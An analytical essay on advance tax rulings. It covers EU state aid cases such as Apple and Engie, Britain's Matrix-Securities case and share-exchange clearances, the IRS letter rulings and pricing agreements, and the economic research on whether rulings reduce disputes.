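The Fiat and Amazon cases depended on the arm's length principle, under which related companies should charge each other what unrelated companies would. Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024) explains that in Fiat, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission could not apply its own European version of the principle if it departed from national law. In Amazon, the Commission had relied on OECD guidelines without showing that Luxembourg had adopted them. The Commission may therefore hold a country only to its own tax law.

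### Engie and the anti-abuse rule

Engie, a French energy group, had an arrangement much like the hybrid loan, but with both sides in Luxembourg. If an Engie subsidiary earned €100 million, it paid tax on a small margin, say €1 million, and deducted the other €99 million as an addition to a loan that it would repay in shares. When it issued the shares, another Engie company received the value and treated it as exempt income from a shareholding, so Luxembourg taxed the €99 million in neither company.

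The Commission argued that Luxembourg should not have exempted the parent company's income when it had allowed the subsidiary a deduction. The Court held that the Commission must normally accept a country's reading of its own tax law if that reading is compatible with the wording. Luxembourg did not read its law as making the parent's exemption depend on the tax paid by the subsidiary.

The Commission's second argument was based on Luxembourg's GAAR, which officials can use against someone who chooses an inappropriate legal form to save tax and has no real non-tax reason for it. The Commission argued that Engie's arrangement plainly met this test, so by approving it the officials had given Engie an advantage that Luxembourg's normal law did not allow. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, agreed in 2021.

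The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a country's failure to apply its general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) gives a selective advantage only if it departs from that country's own court decisions or administrative practice on the rule. Without this limit, the Commission would be deciding for itself what counts as abuse in Luxembourg.

This is a reasonable answer, because honest officials in different countries will draw the line in different places. But it has the awkward consequence that a government can make its rulings safer from challenge by neglecting its own GAAR. If a country has used its GAAR against fifty loans like Engie's and then spares the fifty-first, the Commission can compare that ruling with the earlier cases, but it has very little to compare if the country has hardly ever used the rule.

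### Apple's Irish branches

Apple sold its products outside the Americas largely through companies registered in Ireland but not tax resident there. Ireland taxed only the profits of their Irish branches, and rulings in 1991 and 2007 settled how to calculate those profits.

According to Lexxion's *Although Member States Are Free to Determine their Tax Systems*, the 1991 method set the taxable profit of the branch that handled sales at 12.5 per cent of its operating costs, excluding the cost of the goods it resold. If the branch spent €40 million on staff, offices and warehouses, its taxable profit would have been €5 million, whether it sold €1 billion of Apple products or €20 billion. Apple assigned the rest of the profit to the companies' head offices, which had no employees or premises outside the branches and, according to Cleary Gottlieb, paid no tax anywhere.

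The Commission decided in 2016 that the profits from Apple's intellectual property licences belonged to the Irish branches. The General Court annulled that decision in 2020, but the Court of Justice restored it on 10 September 2024. Irish law taxed the income that arose through a branch, and Ireland accepted that applying this rule meant looking at the branch's functions, assets and risks. The branches had many important functions, and there was no consistent evidence that the head offices had made strategic decisions about the licences.

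Apple's strongest argument was that people in California made the important decisions. But the American parent was a separate company, and Irish law did not allow its work to count as the head offices' work. Apple had also chosen to transfer costs and risks to the Irish-registered companies under a cost-sharing agreement, so it had little basis for objecting when the Court gave weight to that choice.

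Eubelius' *The Apple judgment* (2024) reconciles the result with the Engie and Amazon cases by saying that countries may still define taxable income, but that Ireland had misapplied its own definition. That explanation is right but incomplete. Cleary Gottlieb points out that Apple and Ireland may also have missed a chance to contest the Commission's account of the normal Irish system, including the arm's length principle. The General Court had accepted that account, and they did not challenge the finding when the Commission appealed. The Fiat judgment might later have given them a good argument, but by then it was too late to make it. A case note in the British Tax Review, *European Commission v Ireland* (2025), is more critical of the judgment and concludes that "anything may happen in a court-room".

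### Relying on a ruling

With interest, Apple had to pay €14.3 billion. Its companies objected that nobody could have foreseen the Commission's reasoning in 1991 or 2007. In *Commission v Ireland* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the ban on state aid had applied to Ireland since it joined the European Communities in 1973, and that earlier cases on tax and state aid made the reasoning foreseeable.

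They also rejected the argument that the Commission had waited too long. Ireland had never notified the Commission of the rulings. The Commission learned of them only in May 2013, through a United States Senate inquiry into Apple's taxes, and wrote to Ireland the next month. Secrecy may therefore have deprived Apple of a possible defence, though perhaps not a strong one. *Navigating the tension between recovery obligations and the principle of legitimate expectation* (2026) notes that the Court has refused to protect companies merely because a tax regime ran for years without intervention. Apple did benefit from the ten-year limit on the Commission's power to recover aid, so the bill went back to 2003 rather than 1991.

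Under EU law, a company that has received state aid can't normally rely on the aid being lawful unless the government notified the European Commission of it. An assurance counts only if it is precise, unconditional and from an EU institution, so a promise from a national tax office is not enough.

A national ruling doesn't protect a company from recovery, because if it did, a government could protect any subsidy by writing it into a ruling. Recovery is meant to take back an advantage that the company's competitors never had, not to punish the company. But a company that chose Ireland because of a ruling can't go back and choose another country. It also can't notify the Commission of the ruling itself, and a government that believes the ruling just applies the law sees no reason to do so.

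An advance ruling binds the body that issues it, but not a body above it. Ireland stood by its rulings and went to court alongside Apple to avoid receiving the money, but the money was still recovered. Recovery did not depend on Apple having hidden anything from Irish officials, which is a separate way to lose a ruling. Similarly, India's Supreme Court declined to treat Tiger Global's Mauritian certificates as conclusive. Before relying on a ruling, a company should ask whether the authority will honour it and who else could overturn the result.

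Martin has no need to ask about the Commission, at least, because state aid rules are about businesses and his house isn't one.

### The remaining Belgian cases

The Court of Justice may soon have to decide how wrong a ruling must be before the Commission can challenge it. Between 2004 and 2014, Belgium issued 66 rulings that exempted the "excess profit" of 55 companies in multinational groups. Officials estimated what a similar company outside a group would earn. If a Belgian company expected to make €10 million and the estimate was €6 million, the authority exempted 40 per cent of its actual profits for five years.

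The statute was much narrower. It allowed an adjustment where two related companies in different countries had agreed terms that unrelated companies would not have agreed, and where the same profit appeared in both companies' results. The Belgian officials gave the exemption without requiring any such transaction.

The Commission ruled against Belgium's tax exemption scheme in 2016, lost in court in 2019, won on appeal in 2021 and then won in the General Court in September 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court rules €700 million Belgian tax exemption scheme illegal*. KPMG's *Latest CJEU, EFTA and ECHR* reports that the Commission opened 39 separate investigations into individual rulings after the 2019 defeat.

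Several companies appealed again. On 26 March 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (Kokott, 2026) advised the Court to reject most of their arguments. An Advocate General is an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges. By early December, the Court did not appear to have decided the appeals.

Kokott proposed that the Commission should check only whether a national authority's reading of its law is plausible. Otherwise the Commission would have to master 27 tax systems and would become a supreme tax inspector. Under her test, an ordinary mistake would not make a ruling state aid. The Belgian practice failed even this lenient test, because nobody could plausibly explain how the officials had dropped a condition stated in the text.

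Unlike Apple, the companies said they had relied on a consistent and publicly known practice. Kokott thought this did not help them, because the mistake should have been obvious to any taxpayer who read the statute. But her opinion leaves open whether a national ruling could ever protect a company that relied on a less obvious mistake. She also recommended cancelling the Commission's fallback order to recover money from other companies in the same groups, because those companies had not received the rulings and the Commission had not shown that they benefited.

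If the Court agrees, companies will have a fairly practical test. A ruling on a real ambiguity should be safe from the Commission, but a company should worry about a ruling that gives it much more than the statute seems to allow.

### Exchange and publication

Since 2017, EU tax authorities have automatically sent each other summaries of their rulings on cross-border arrangements. In the German loan example, Luxembourg would now tell Germany about its ruling. German officials could ask for more details and might then challenge the €10 million deduction. This exchange works quite well against arrangements that depend on one tax authority not knowing what another has agreed.

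It helps the second furniture chain less, because the authorities do not publish the summaries. The Commission receives only limited information and may not use it to look for state aid. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Tax Alert* reports that the Commission has opened a consultation on possibly recasting the directive on cooperation between tax authorities, which contains the exchange rules.

Companies may also seek assurances that officials do not have to share with other countries. Lederman discusses the later "LuxLetters" scandal over an alleged new procedure for secretly obtaining rulings in Luxembourg. If the allegation is right, some of the demand for secret rulings continued after the reforms.

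Other countries publish rulings after removing the taxpayer's name. The United States does this with its private letter rulings, Australia publishes edited versions of private rulings, and the Netherlands has published anonymous summaries of its international rulings since 2019. An American company can't rely on another taxpayer's ruling as precedent, but its lawyers can read it to learn how the IRS interprets the law.

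Removing the name from a published ruling may not hide the taxpayer. If only one company in a small country is building a gas terminal, its competitors will recognise the ruling and learn about its plans. The authority can remove more facts, but the answer often depends on them. HMRC's example of R's interest-free loan, for instance, would be misleading without the age of the trust. Some companies with honest plans might stop asking for rulings if they expected competitors to read them.

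Delaying publication would help protect commercial secrets, since a competitor gains little from learning about a terminal that is already open. But the second furniture chain would keep paying €290,000 in the meantime. The authority could immediately publish the legal point, which here is that it accepts a 1 per cent margin on loans within a group, and hold back the details of the deal for a few years. Luxembourg's officials might have been slower to accept 1 per cent if they had expected to announce it.

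## The Matrix-Securities case: rulings given on incomplete or changing facts

Ireland stood by the rulings it gave Apple, and a higher body overturned the result. But an authority may want to withdraw its own ruling, perhaps because the applicant left something out or an official made a mistake. Both happened in Matrix-Securities, the leading British case.

### Full disclosure and a clear answer

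Many British rulings have no basis in statute. A taxpayer who wants to hold the authority to one must rely on legitimate expectation, a doctrine that lets judges stop a public body from breaking a promise when that would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The High Court set out the conditions for applying it to tax rulings in MFK Underwriting (1990). The taxpayer must make full and frank disclosure, according to Casemine's summary of a later case. The authority's answer must also be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", as quoted in the case note *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*.

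If Martin asked an inspector whether family trusts were acceptable, and the inspector replied that they usually were, Martin could not rely on that reply, because his question left out his own facts and the inspector qualified the answer with "usually".

Answering the authority's questions may not be enough either. In the earlier Preston case, an inspector asked why shares in a company called Gymboon had risen in value so quickly and what exactly the company did. Mr Preston replied that it dealt in shares and commodities and had made substantial profits. His reply fell short of full and accurate disclosure, according to vLex's *R v Commissioners of Inland Revenue, ex parte Preston*.

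### The Docklands scheme

In 1993 Matrix Securities was trying to raise £95 million from investors for a trust that would own three office blocks in London's Docklands. The blocks were in an enterprise zone, where the government encouraged building by letting investors deduct the cost from their taxable income. At the top tax rate of 40 per cent, deducting £95 million would save them £38 million in tax.

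The real cost was much lower. Matrix had offered £8 million to the receiver selling the property, according to Tax Management India's *1994 (2) TMI 310*, a summary of the case. About £10 million more would go to Wimpey, a construction company. Real spending of £18 million would have justified a tax saving of only £7.2 million. The Independent's *Taxman wins verdict* (1993) reported that the money left after buying the blocks was for rental guarantees and a reserve for property taxes. The judges concluded that the scheme relied on circular payments that cancelled each other out.

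Investors probably would not have joined without the tax relief, so Matrix wanted an assurance that they would get it. The scheme included a put option, a right to make somebody else buy an asset at an agreed price. In a letter of 6 May 1993, the Inland Revenue's Financial Institutions Division had indicated that it would handle schemes with put options itself. According to the headnote to the House of Lords' *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex p Matrix Securities Ltd* (1994), head office had also warned that assurances from local offices would not be binding.

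Matrix's solicitors wrote to a local inspector anyway, on 15 July. They gave the price as £95 million and did not mention the £8 million. The inspector approved the scheme twelve days later and confirmed his approval in September.

Then the Revenue's specialists found out and revoked the clearance. A High Court judge rejected Matrix's challenge on 22 October. By then Matrix had raised more than £40 million but was not cashing the cheques. It lost again in the Court of Appeal, by two votes to one, and in the House of Lords in February 1994.

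### Why the Revenue could withdraw

Lord Browne-Wilkinson said the Revenue can abuse its power by demanding tax contrary to a clearance. But he saw nothing unfair in going back on a clearance that the Revenue had given without knowing the relevant circumstances. An inspector can't sensibly judge a claim based on a price of £95 million if he doesn't know that the buyer has offered the seller £8 million.

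This is convincing, although the inspector was careless too. Lord Griffiths, quoted in *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex Parte Matrix Securities Ltd*, called the clearance "a bad mistake". He thought a careful reader of the solicitors' letter would have recognised an avoidance scheme, or at least sent the letter to the specialists. *The Revenue Giveth—The Revenue Taketh Away* (1994), a Cambridge Law Journal article, notes that none of the nine judges who heard the case suggested that Matrix or its advisers had acted in bad faith. So an applicant can lose a ruling through an honest omission, even if the official had enough information to ask the right question.

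Lord Griffiths also thought the Revenue should be free to correct a mistake before the public's money went into the scheme, as it had done here, even if the applicant had written to the right office and described everything clearly. It would be different if someone had already acted on the clearance in good faith. In an earlier case, Camacq, the Revenue withdrew a ruling after three weeks, before the taxpayer had carried out the transaction, and the judge saw no evidence of significant harm in the meantime.

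Applicants often spend money before a deal is complete, though, if only on lawyers and brochures. Lord Griffiths suggested that if Matrix had been entitled to rely on the clearance and had spent money promoting the scheme, the Revenue should in fairness have repaid it. The Revenue strenuously resisted this, and the judges didn't have to decide the point. Repayment seems a good idea. If Matrix had disclosed everything and spent £500,000 on promotion, repaying that would have cost the Treasury far less than honouring the clearance, and would have given the Revenue a reason to read applicants' letters carefully.

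### When a clearance is void

For some transactions, Parliament has replaced this argument about fairness with a fixed rule. When shareholders exchange shares in one company for shares or loan notes in another, they normally pay no tax on their gain until they dispose of what they received. Section 137 of the *Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992* can cancel this postponement if there is avoidance. Under section 138, either company can ask HMRC to confirm beforehand that section 137 will not apply.

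HMRC has 30 days to decide on an application or ask for more information, and another 30 days once the company answers. Silence doesn't count as approval, though it can in France. But if HMRC refuses or misses the deadline, the company has 30 days to have the application sent to a tribunal, which can grant the clearance itself. Companies that use Britain's new service for large projects have no right to send their applications to a tribunal.

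A clearance, whether from HMRC or the tribunal, is void if the application does not "fully and accurately disclose all facts and considerations" that are material to the decision. The Matrix judges had to ask whether it was unfair of the Revenue to change its mind, but that question doesn't arise if the clearance is void. The Act makes no exception for innocent omissions or for companies that have already completed the deal. This is strict, but it is reasonable to make the company responsible for its application, because HMRC can't investigate much in 30 days and has to trust what it is told.

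The rule can also hurt people who had no part in the application. HMRC's *CG52631*, a page of its internal manual, says that only the two companies can apply, for practical reasons. But the shareholders usually owe the tax, and if the directors leave out something important, even a shareholder who never saw the application loses the clearance. Under the old version of section 137, HMRC could then immediately tax shareholders with more than 5 per cent, even if they had gained nothing from the avoidance. The version that took effect on 26 November 2025 lets HMRC adjust only the tax of those who benefit. Dalton and Murphy, writing for two professional bodies of tax advisers, reported that both wanted anyone affected to be able to apply for a clearance.

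That change in the law also put a time limit on existing clearances. A company with a clearance from before 26 November could rely on it only by issuing the new shares before 26 January 2026, according to HMRC's *CG-APP19*. A company whose deal was still waiting for a regulator's approval in March had to apply again under the new test.

### The American rules

The IRS reissues its rules on private letter rulings every year. The current version, Revenue Procedure 2026-1 (*Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2025), requires an applicant to supply a complete statement of the facts and sign a declaration under penalty of perjury.

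When an examiner later reviews the tax return, she must check whether the applicant described the controlling facts accurately, carried out the transaction substantially as proposed, and reported it as the ruling required. She must also check whether the law has changed. If she thinks the IRS should revoke the ruling, she must refer the matter to the office that issued it before proceeding. This protects taxpayers from an examiner who simply disagrees with the specialists.

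The IRS revokes a ruling retroactively if the applicant misstated or omitted controlling facts, or if the facts had materially changed by the time of the transaction. It does the same if the controlling facts change during a continuing arrangement. The taxpayer can ask the IRS to limit the retroactive effect.

The IRS may also revoke a ruling because it was wrong or no longer fits the IRS's current views. It generally doesn't do so retroactively if the law has not changed, the ruling was about a proposed transaction, and the taxpayer relied on it in good faith and would be harmed by retroactive revocation. Suppose a company has a ruling that an annual payment is tax-free, and the IRS revokes it after three payments. The company would ordinarily owe tax on the fourth payment but not on the first three. A taxpayer who completed a transaction before getting the ruling doesn't have this protection,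 because he can't have relied on it.

Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Revoking Investment Tax Credit Ruling on Accounting Method Changes* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the IRS revoked a 2019 ruling about investment tax credits. The only reason given in the letter is that the IRS was reconsidering its position, according to the text reproduced in Ezel's *IRS revokes a 2019 investment-tax-credit ruling, but only going forward*. The IRS did not apply the revocation retroactively.

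New legislation, a tax treaty, a Supreme Court decision or new regulations can also end a ruling. The taxpayer may then lose the usual protection for past transactions, since it depends on the law staying the same. This is hard on a taxpayer who did nothing wrong, but without this rule an official's letter could exempt one company from a law that everyone else must follow.

### Four ways for Martin to lose a ruling

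Suppose Martin's country starts giving rulings on its GAAR, and he gets one before he puts the house into the trust. He has £100,000 of tax at stake.

| What goes wrong | Martin's case | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A stated fact was never true | He writes that his son's business owes £300,000, because his son told him so. It owes £20,000. | Martin |
| He omitted a fact | He doesn't mention that a neighbour has agreed to buy the house in four years. | Martin |
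| A fact changed later | His son moves abroad after four months. | Martin |
| The authority made a mistake | The official misreads the exemption, which doesn't cover Martin's house. | The authority, once Martin has acted on the ruling |

Martin may have honestly believed his son about the debts, but he could have asked to see the accounts, and the official could not easily have checked them. If an honest belief were enough for the ruling to stand, Ruth's adviser would make sure she believed whatever helped her case.

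Omissions are harder to judge, because nobody can disclose everything. In a 2009 case, HMRC had withdrawn a VAT ruling from MPS, an organisation that used lawyers abroad. HMRC had found that MPS could veto expert witnesses, decide settlements and control the lawyers, and it argued that a 1998 letter from MPS's accountants had not revealed this. MPS insisted that the letter was full and proper disclosure, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. It also argued that an officer who visited in 2001 had raised no objection. This second argument looks weak under the MFK rule, because an officer's silence is hardly a clear answer. But the dispute over the letter could happen to any applicant who describes what the contracts say and leaves out how people work in practice.

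If Martin's son moves away early, Martin loses the ruling even though nobody is to blame, because the authority approved a plan in which the son stayed. HMRC likewise tells companies that a clearance covers only the facts they described, and that they should apply again if the transaction changes. Martin could reduce the risk by asking at the start what would happen if his son left within a year.

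The authority should bear the loss from its mistake because Martin went to it to find out what the law was. He would have little reason to ask if he also had to check the answer. But if the official notices the error before Martin acts on the answer, Martin can still keep the house, or sell it and pay the tax, so he loses little.

If Martin loses the ruling because of the facts, he doesn't automatically owe £100,000. He is back where he would have been without a ruling, and the authority must still show that the trust was abusive. If his son really needed the house, Martin may well win. If an official instead misread the exemption, the tax was due all along, and either Martin or other taxpayers must pay it.

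### When the missing fact is a motive

*CG-APP20*, HMRC's guidance on the new version of section 137, gives an example that shows which facts matter in a purpose test. Mr X owns 40 per cent of a company, and a multinational group offers £25 million in cash for the whole of it. Mr X is planning to emigrate and asks for his £10 million in loan notes instead, so that he can cash them in after he has left and is outside British capital gains tax. His gain is £9.5 million, so at 24 per cent he would save £2.28 million in tax. HMRC would apply section 137 and tax him on the gain. It would be less likely to do so if the buyer had offered loan notes to all the shareholders from the start, even if Mr X was thinking of emigrating.

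The correspondence will show that the buyer first offered cash and that Mr X asked for the change, but there may be no written record of his plan to emigrate. Suppose he tells the directors that he wants the loan notes for the interest, the company gets a clearance, and he moves to Portugal a year later. £2.28 million then depends on when he decided to move. If he had been planning it all along, the application left out a material fact and the clearance is void, but if he decided only after an unexpected job offer, the application was complete and the clearance stands.

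HMRC can easily tell whether an applicant left out a price or the price changed later, because the offers are in writing and dated. But an intention the applicant left out can look exactly like a later change of mind, so HMRC would have to look for evidence from before the sale, such as a visa application or an email to a Lisbon estate agent.

HMRC's guidance makes this slightly easier because the test is the purpose of the arrangements, not the intention of each shareholder who benefits, so the directors don't have to report what every shareholder hopes for. But loan notes have no purpose of their own, and in the example HMRC infers the purpose of the arrangements from what Mr X wanted.

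The new test probably also makes more facts material, because HMRC can now judge parts of a deal separately. Before the change, one seller's loan notes might have seemed a minor detail of a £25 million takeover. ICAEW's *Budget 2025 changes to share exchanges and reorganisations rules* says that even under the old test, it was important for applicants to explain each step and anticipate HMRC's doubts about whether parts of a deal were tax-motivated.

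A tax authority that regrets a clearance might go looking for an undisclosed motive. It would probably find one, since most large companies will have an email in which a director is pleased about saving tax. If any such email made a clearance void, companies could rely very little on clearances about a transaction's purpose.

A fairer approach is to treat an omitted fact as material only if it could have changed the decision. For example, a director's cheerful email about the tax saving would add nothing if the company had already told HMRC that Mr X was emigrating and would save £2.28 million, but it would be very damaging if the company had written that nobody had considered tax. Applicants are therefore safer if they disclose how much tax each step saves, who proposed it and when, rather than only assuring HMRC that their motives are commercial.

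## What rulings cost and whether they reduce disputes

Even if Martin disclosed everything and nothing changed afterwards, applying for a ruling might not be worth it. He would have to pay a fee, wait, and draw the authority's attention to a house it might never have noticed. Companies face the same choice with more money at stake. There is little evidence that rulings prevent disputes.

### Why few taxpayers ask

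In 2007 American taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS, but the IRS issued only 1,436 private letter rulings. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, set out to explain why so few people used them. The usual fee of $10,000 may have put some people off, but the number of rulings stayed roughly level from 1993 to 2006, while the fee rose a great deal over much the same period.

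Givati's main explanation is that applying turns a small chance of an inspection into a certainty. Suppose Martin's country gives rulings on its GAAR and audits 1 per cent of tax returns, about the American rate for individuals in 2007. If an official examined his trust, Martin would have a 30 per cent chance of owing £100,000. His expected bill is £300 if he just files his return, but £30,000 plus the fee if he applies for a ruling, because an official will then certainly examine the trust. If the ruling goes against him, he will owe the £100,000 whenever he sells the house, with or without the trust. Applying would be cheaper only if the penalty for getting it wrong were more than £9.9 million.

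Martin might pay well over £300 to stop worrying, but probably not £30,000. Published examples and safe harbours suit him better because he can use them without telling anyone.

Large companies have less to lose if a ruling request prompts an audit, since the IRS audited all of them in some industries in 2004. But a request can also alert auditors to an issue they would have missed. Suppose a company has $10 million at stake on an issue that auditors notice 60 per cent of the time, and a 30 per cent chance of losing if they notice it. Its expected bill is $1.8 million if it doesn't ask for a ruling and $3 million if it does.

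The company would also be asking specialists at IRS headquarters, who write the rulings and make fewer mistakes than local auditors. Givati argues that a taxpayer should prefer the auditors because he can accept a mistake in his favour and appeal against one that isn't. The IRS also publishes its rulings with names removed, so it has to expect other taxpayers to cite a generous one, whereas a concession in an audit stays private.

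Givati argues that going ahead without a ruling can strengthen a taxpayer's position. In his example, a deal earns $100,000 before tax, and the tax is either $20,000 or $80,000. A court would choose the higher figure four times out of five, so the taxpayer would keep $32,000 on average. A different deal would leave him $40,000 after tax. If he asks for a ruling first and the IRS says $80,000, he takes the other deal, and no court considers the question. But if he has already done the first deal, he will go to court, because an expected $32,000 is better than the $20,000 he would keep by giving in. The IRS may then concede, since losing would set a precedent and cost it tax from many other people.

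Still, asking for a ruling has two advantages. An applicant can threaten to drop the deal if the answer is no, which works if dropping it would reduce the tax the IRS collects. The applicant also avoids penalties, although Givati thought these were a small risk for anyone with a reasonable position and good advice. He was writing in 2009, before the economic substance penalty, but the IRS won't rule on that doctrine anyway.

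People do apply for a ruling when a mistake would be disastrous. If a company splits off part of its business and the split fails to qualify as tax-free, both the company and its shareholders can owe tax, and the shareholders may sue the managers. In 2007 the IRS issued 123 rulings on such splits and on the dealings of private foundations.

### When a ruling raises investment

A ruling can also change whether a company invests. Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues (2015) model this choice in *Boon or Bane*. In their example, converted to pounds, there is a 40 per cent chance that the tax authority will take the harsher view of a project, which would add £10 million to the tax bill. The expected extra tax is £4 million, so without a ruling the company invests only if the project would otherwise make more than that.

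| Profit after tax if the authority agrees with the company | Without a ruling | With a ruling | Most the company would pay for the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 million | Does not invest | Invests if the answer is favourable | £1.8 million |
| £6 million | Invests | Invests only if the answer is favourable | £1.6 million |
| £12 million | Invests | Invests whatever the answer | Nothing |

The ruling raises the chance that the £3 million project goes ahead from zero to 60 per cent, but lowers it for the £6 million project from 100 per cent to 60. Rulings therefore encourage investment in marginal projects but discourage it in somewhat better ones. The company with the £12 million project faces the same legal doubt but has no use for a ruling, so low demand for rulings doesn't show that the law is clear.

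In the basic model, an authority that cares only about revenue loses revenue by offering rulings. If the possible profits are spread evenly between zero and £10 million, it gains as many projects as it loses, but the lost projects are more profitable and so would have paid more tax. It also gives up the chance of collecting the extra £10 million from companies that would have invested and then lost the dispute. It does best by charging £2.4 million, the most that any company would pay, so almost no company applies.

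Real fees are far lower than this. Diller and colleagues list fees from around 2015 that ran up to $11,500 in the United States, €20,000 in Austria and about €110,000 in Germany. Fewer than half of the OECD countries charged anything. Britain's new service for large projects is free for now. In the model, an authority has reason to charge less because applications may save it audit work and may reveal doubtful points that its auditors would have missed.

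The second reason is also Givati's explanation of why taxpayers don't apply. If auditors would overlook the issue half the time, the company with the £6 million project can expect £4 million without a ruling and £3.6 million with one. The authority would have to pay the company £400,000 to make up the difference.

*How Much to Pay for Tax Certainty* (Chen, Hieber and Sureth-Sloane, 2022) finds that paying applicants can make sense when tax is very uncertain. Its model adds companies that dislike risk and projects that may lose money. Rulings then encourage risky investment, especially if the tax system treats losses generously. But every ruling in this model fixes a tax rate between the good outcome and the bad one, which is more like negotiating a tax rate than asking whether a plan is abusive. The model therefore leaves out the refusals that stop projects in the earlier model.

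### What businesses report

*Tax Certainty* (2017), by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, reports on a survey of more than 700 businesses headquartered in 62 jurisdictions. Over 60 per cent said that uncertainty about corporate tax and VAT was very or extremely important to their decisions on whether and where to invest. In a companion survey of 25 tax administrations, over 80 per cent called certainty a very high or extremely high priority.

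Businesses ranked problems with tax administration, including bureaucracy and inconsistent treatment, among the main causes of uncertainty. A ruling should help with inconsistent treatment, because it commits the authority to one answer. It is less likely to help with bureaucracy, since applying for a ruling means more paperwork. Tax administrations blamed aggressive tax planning and taxpayers who did not cooperate.

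The report recommends prompt rulings, clearer laws and better ways of settling disputes. It also warns readers to treat such surveys with caution. Businesses have an incentive to tell governments that uncertainty drives investment away, and a finance director who calls a factor "very important" may have invested regardless. Evidence that uncertainty does harm also doesn't show that rulings reduce that harm.

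Direct tests of rulings are scarce. Chen and colleagues describe their economic effects as "not well understood" and call for others to test the theory. The closest results are discouraging. One study of the LuxLeaks documents found no significant link between rulings and tax risk, and the Dutch audits found none between covenants and corrections. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, calls the research on whether rulings provide certainty "somewhat mixed", which seems fair.

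### Nearly four years for an agreement

The best current figures are for advance pricing agreements, in which a company and one or more tax authorities agree how the company will price transactions within its own group. These agreements deal with the same problem as Australia's zones for offshore hubs. In a bilateral agreement, two countries accept the same pricing method, so they should not both tax the same profit.

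The IRS has to report on its advance pricing agreement (APA) programme every year. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from EY's *APA report for 2024 shows consistent number of APAs executed* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *IRS’s Successful APA Program Faces New Obstacles, Opportunities* (2025).

| American advance pricing agreements | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 167 | 169 | 178 |
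| Agreements completed | 156 | 142 | 110 |
| Median months to complete | 42.0 | 33.5 | 41.6 |

At the end of 2025, 622 applications for advance pricing agreements were waiting at the IRS, which would take more than five years to clear at that year's pace. That year's IRS cuts had helped reduce the office's staff from 126 people to 108, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026). Completed agreements fell by 23 per cent and staff by 14 per cent, so the departures may not explain the whole decline. Other countries can be slower. Ireland concluded one case in 2023 and had 68 open at the end of that year, according to Mondaq's *OECD MAP and APA statistics for 2023*.

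In the United States, the median time from application to signing for a company's first agreement was 45.9 months in 2025. The most common term was five years. If a five-year term began when the company applied, nearly four of those years would pass before signing. The IRS often adds years to the term for this reason. Even so, while it waits, the company has to set its prices and file its returns without the assurance it applied for.

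A signed agreement is very secure. The IRS has completed 2,676 agreements since 1991 and revoked or cancelled only 11. The company must report every year that it is keeping to the terms, and the IRS can check its figures but will not reopen the method. The agreements also rest on critical assumptions, such as no material change in the business, but agreements seem rarely to have ended because an assumption failed.

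Givati expected little growth in applications, for the same reasons that make letter rulings unpopular. When he wrote, the IRS had never received more than about 120 a year, and the fee was $50,000 for a large company. Applications have since grown by about half, to 178 in 2025, but that is still small compared with the thousands of multinationals that price transactions within their own groups. Of the 178, 153 were bilateral. These companies may value agreement between two governments more than Givati allowed, because keeping quiet in one country doesn't protect them from an audit in the other.

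### Settling the dispute afterwards

A company without an agreement can wait to see whether two countries tax the same profit, then ask them to resolve the dispute through the mutual agreement procedure in their tax treaty. The OECD (2025) reports that, across 141 jurisdictions in 2024, these disputes took 27.4 months on average, and 30.9 months if they concerned prices within a group. The governments fully resolved 76 per cent of cases and closed 4 per cent without agreement.

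Only Switzerland, Spain and Denmark met the 24-month target for resolving pricing disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD’s Tax Dispute Resolution Programs Are a Welcome First Step*.

EY's *OECD's 2024 Mutual Agreement Procedure statistics show increase in US cases closed* (2025) reports that the United States took an average of 39.6 months to resolve pricing disputes in 2024, up from 28.5 the year before. Preventing an American dispute through an advance agreement therefore takes about as long as settling one. This comparison slightly understates how long disputes take, because the procedure normally starts only after a tax authority has demanded more money, and the audit may already have taken years. An agreement also covers six years on average, most of them without a dispute. But a company that thinks it has a one in four chance of a dispute could reasonably decide to wait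 and see whether one arises.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

New pricing disputes under the procedure rose by 29 per cent in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Sees Boom in New Tax Dispute Resolution Cases Worldwide* (2025). American applications for pricing agreements rose slightly in the same year. Companies may bring more disputes and apply for more agreements when tax authorities examine their prices more closely, so these increases don't show that agreements cause disputes or fail to prevent them.

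Comparing companies with and without rulings is not much better. Suppose 5 per cent of careful companies and 15 per cent of careless ones get into a dispute, and all the careful companies but none of the careless ones get rulings. The companies with rulings will get into disputes a third as often, even if the rulings have no effect. The bias can also go the other way, because a company with an unusually doubtful tax position has more reason to ask for a ruling. Diller and colleagues cite American research in which companies with moderate tax uncertainty were the most likely to join a cooperative programme, so a researcher can't assume that applicants are either the safest or the riskiest companies.

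A dispute that never happens also leaves no record. The IRS completed 110 agreements in 2025, but it can't tell how many of those companies would otherwise have ended up in court. Some would have had no trouble, either because their prices were fine or because nobody would have checked them.

Authorities often refuse to rule on hard cases, such as questions of purpose. If those are the questions people go to court about, a country could answer every other question in advance and see little change in litigation. Applicants also withdraw some hard cases themselves. From 2002 to 2006, the IRS received an average of 1,652 requests a year for letter rulings, and applicants withdrew about 320 of them. Givati explains that they commonly do this when they learn the answer will be no. The published rulings therefore overstate how often the IRS agrees with applicants, and Poland's success rate may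 mislead in the same way.

Researchers could get round some of this by studying a sudden change in who may apply, much as Diller and colleagues suggest. Britain may have provided one by lowering the threshold for its new service from £1 billion to £300 million. A researcher could compare projects between those two figures with projects just under £300 million, before and after the change. Companies would not have chosen which side of the threshold they fell on, unless they inflated their budgets to qualify. But there may be only a few dozen such projects a year, and any disputes about them will take years to appear.

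### Leaving people in doubt on purpose

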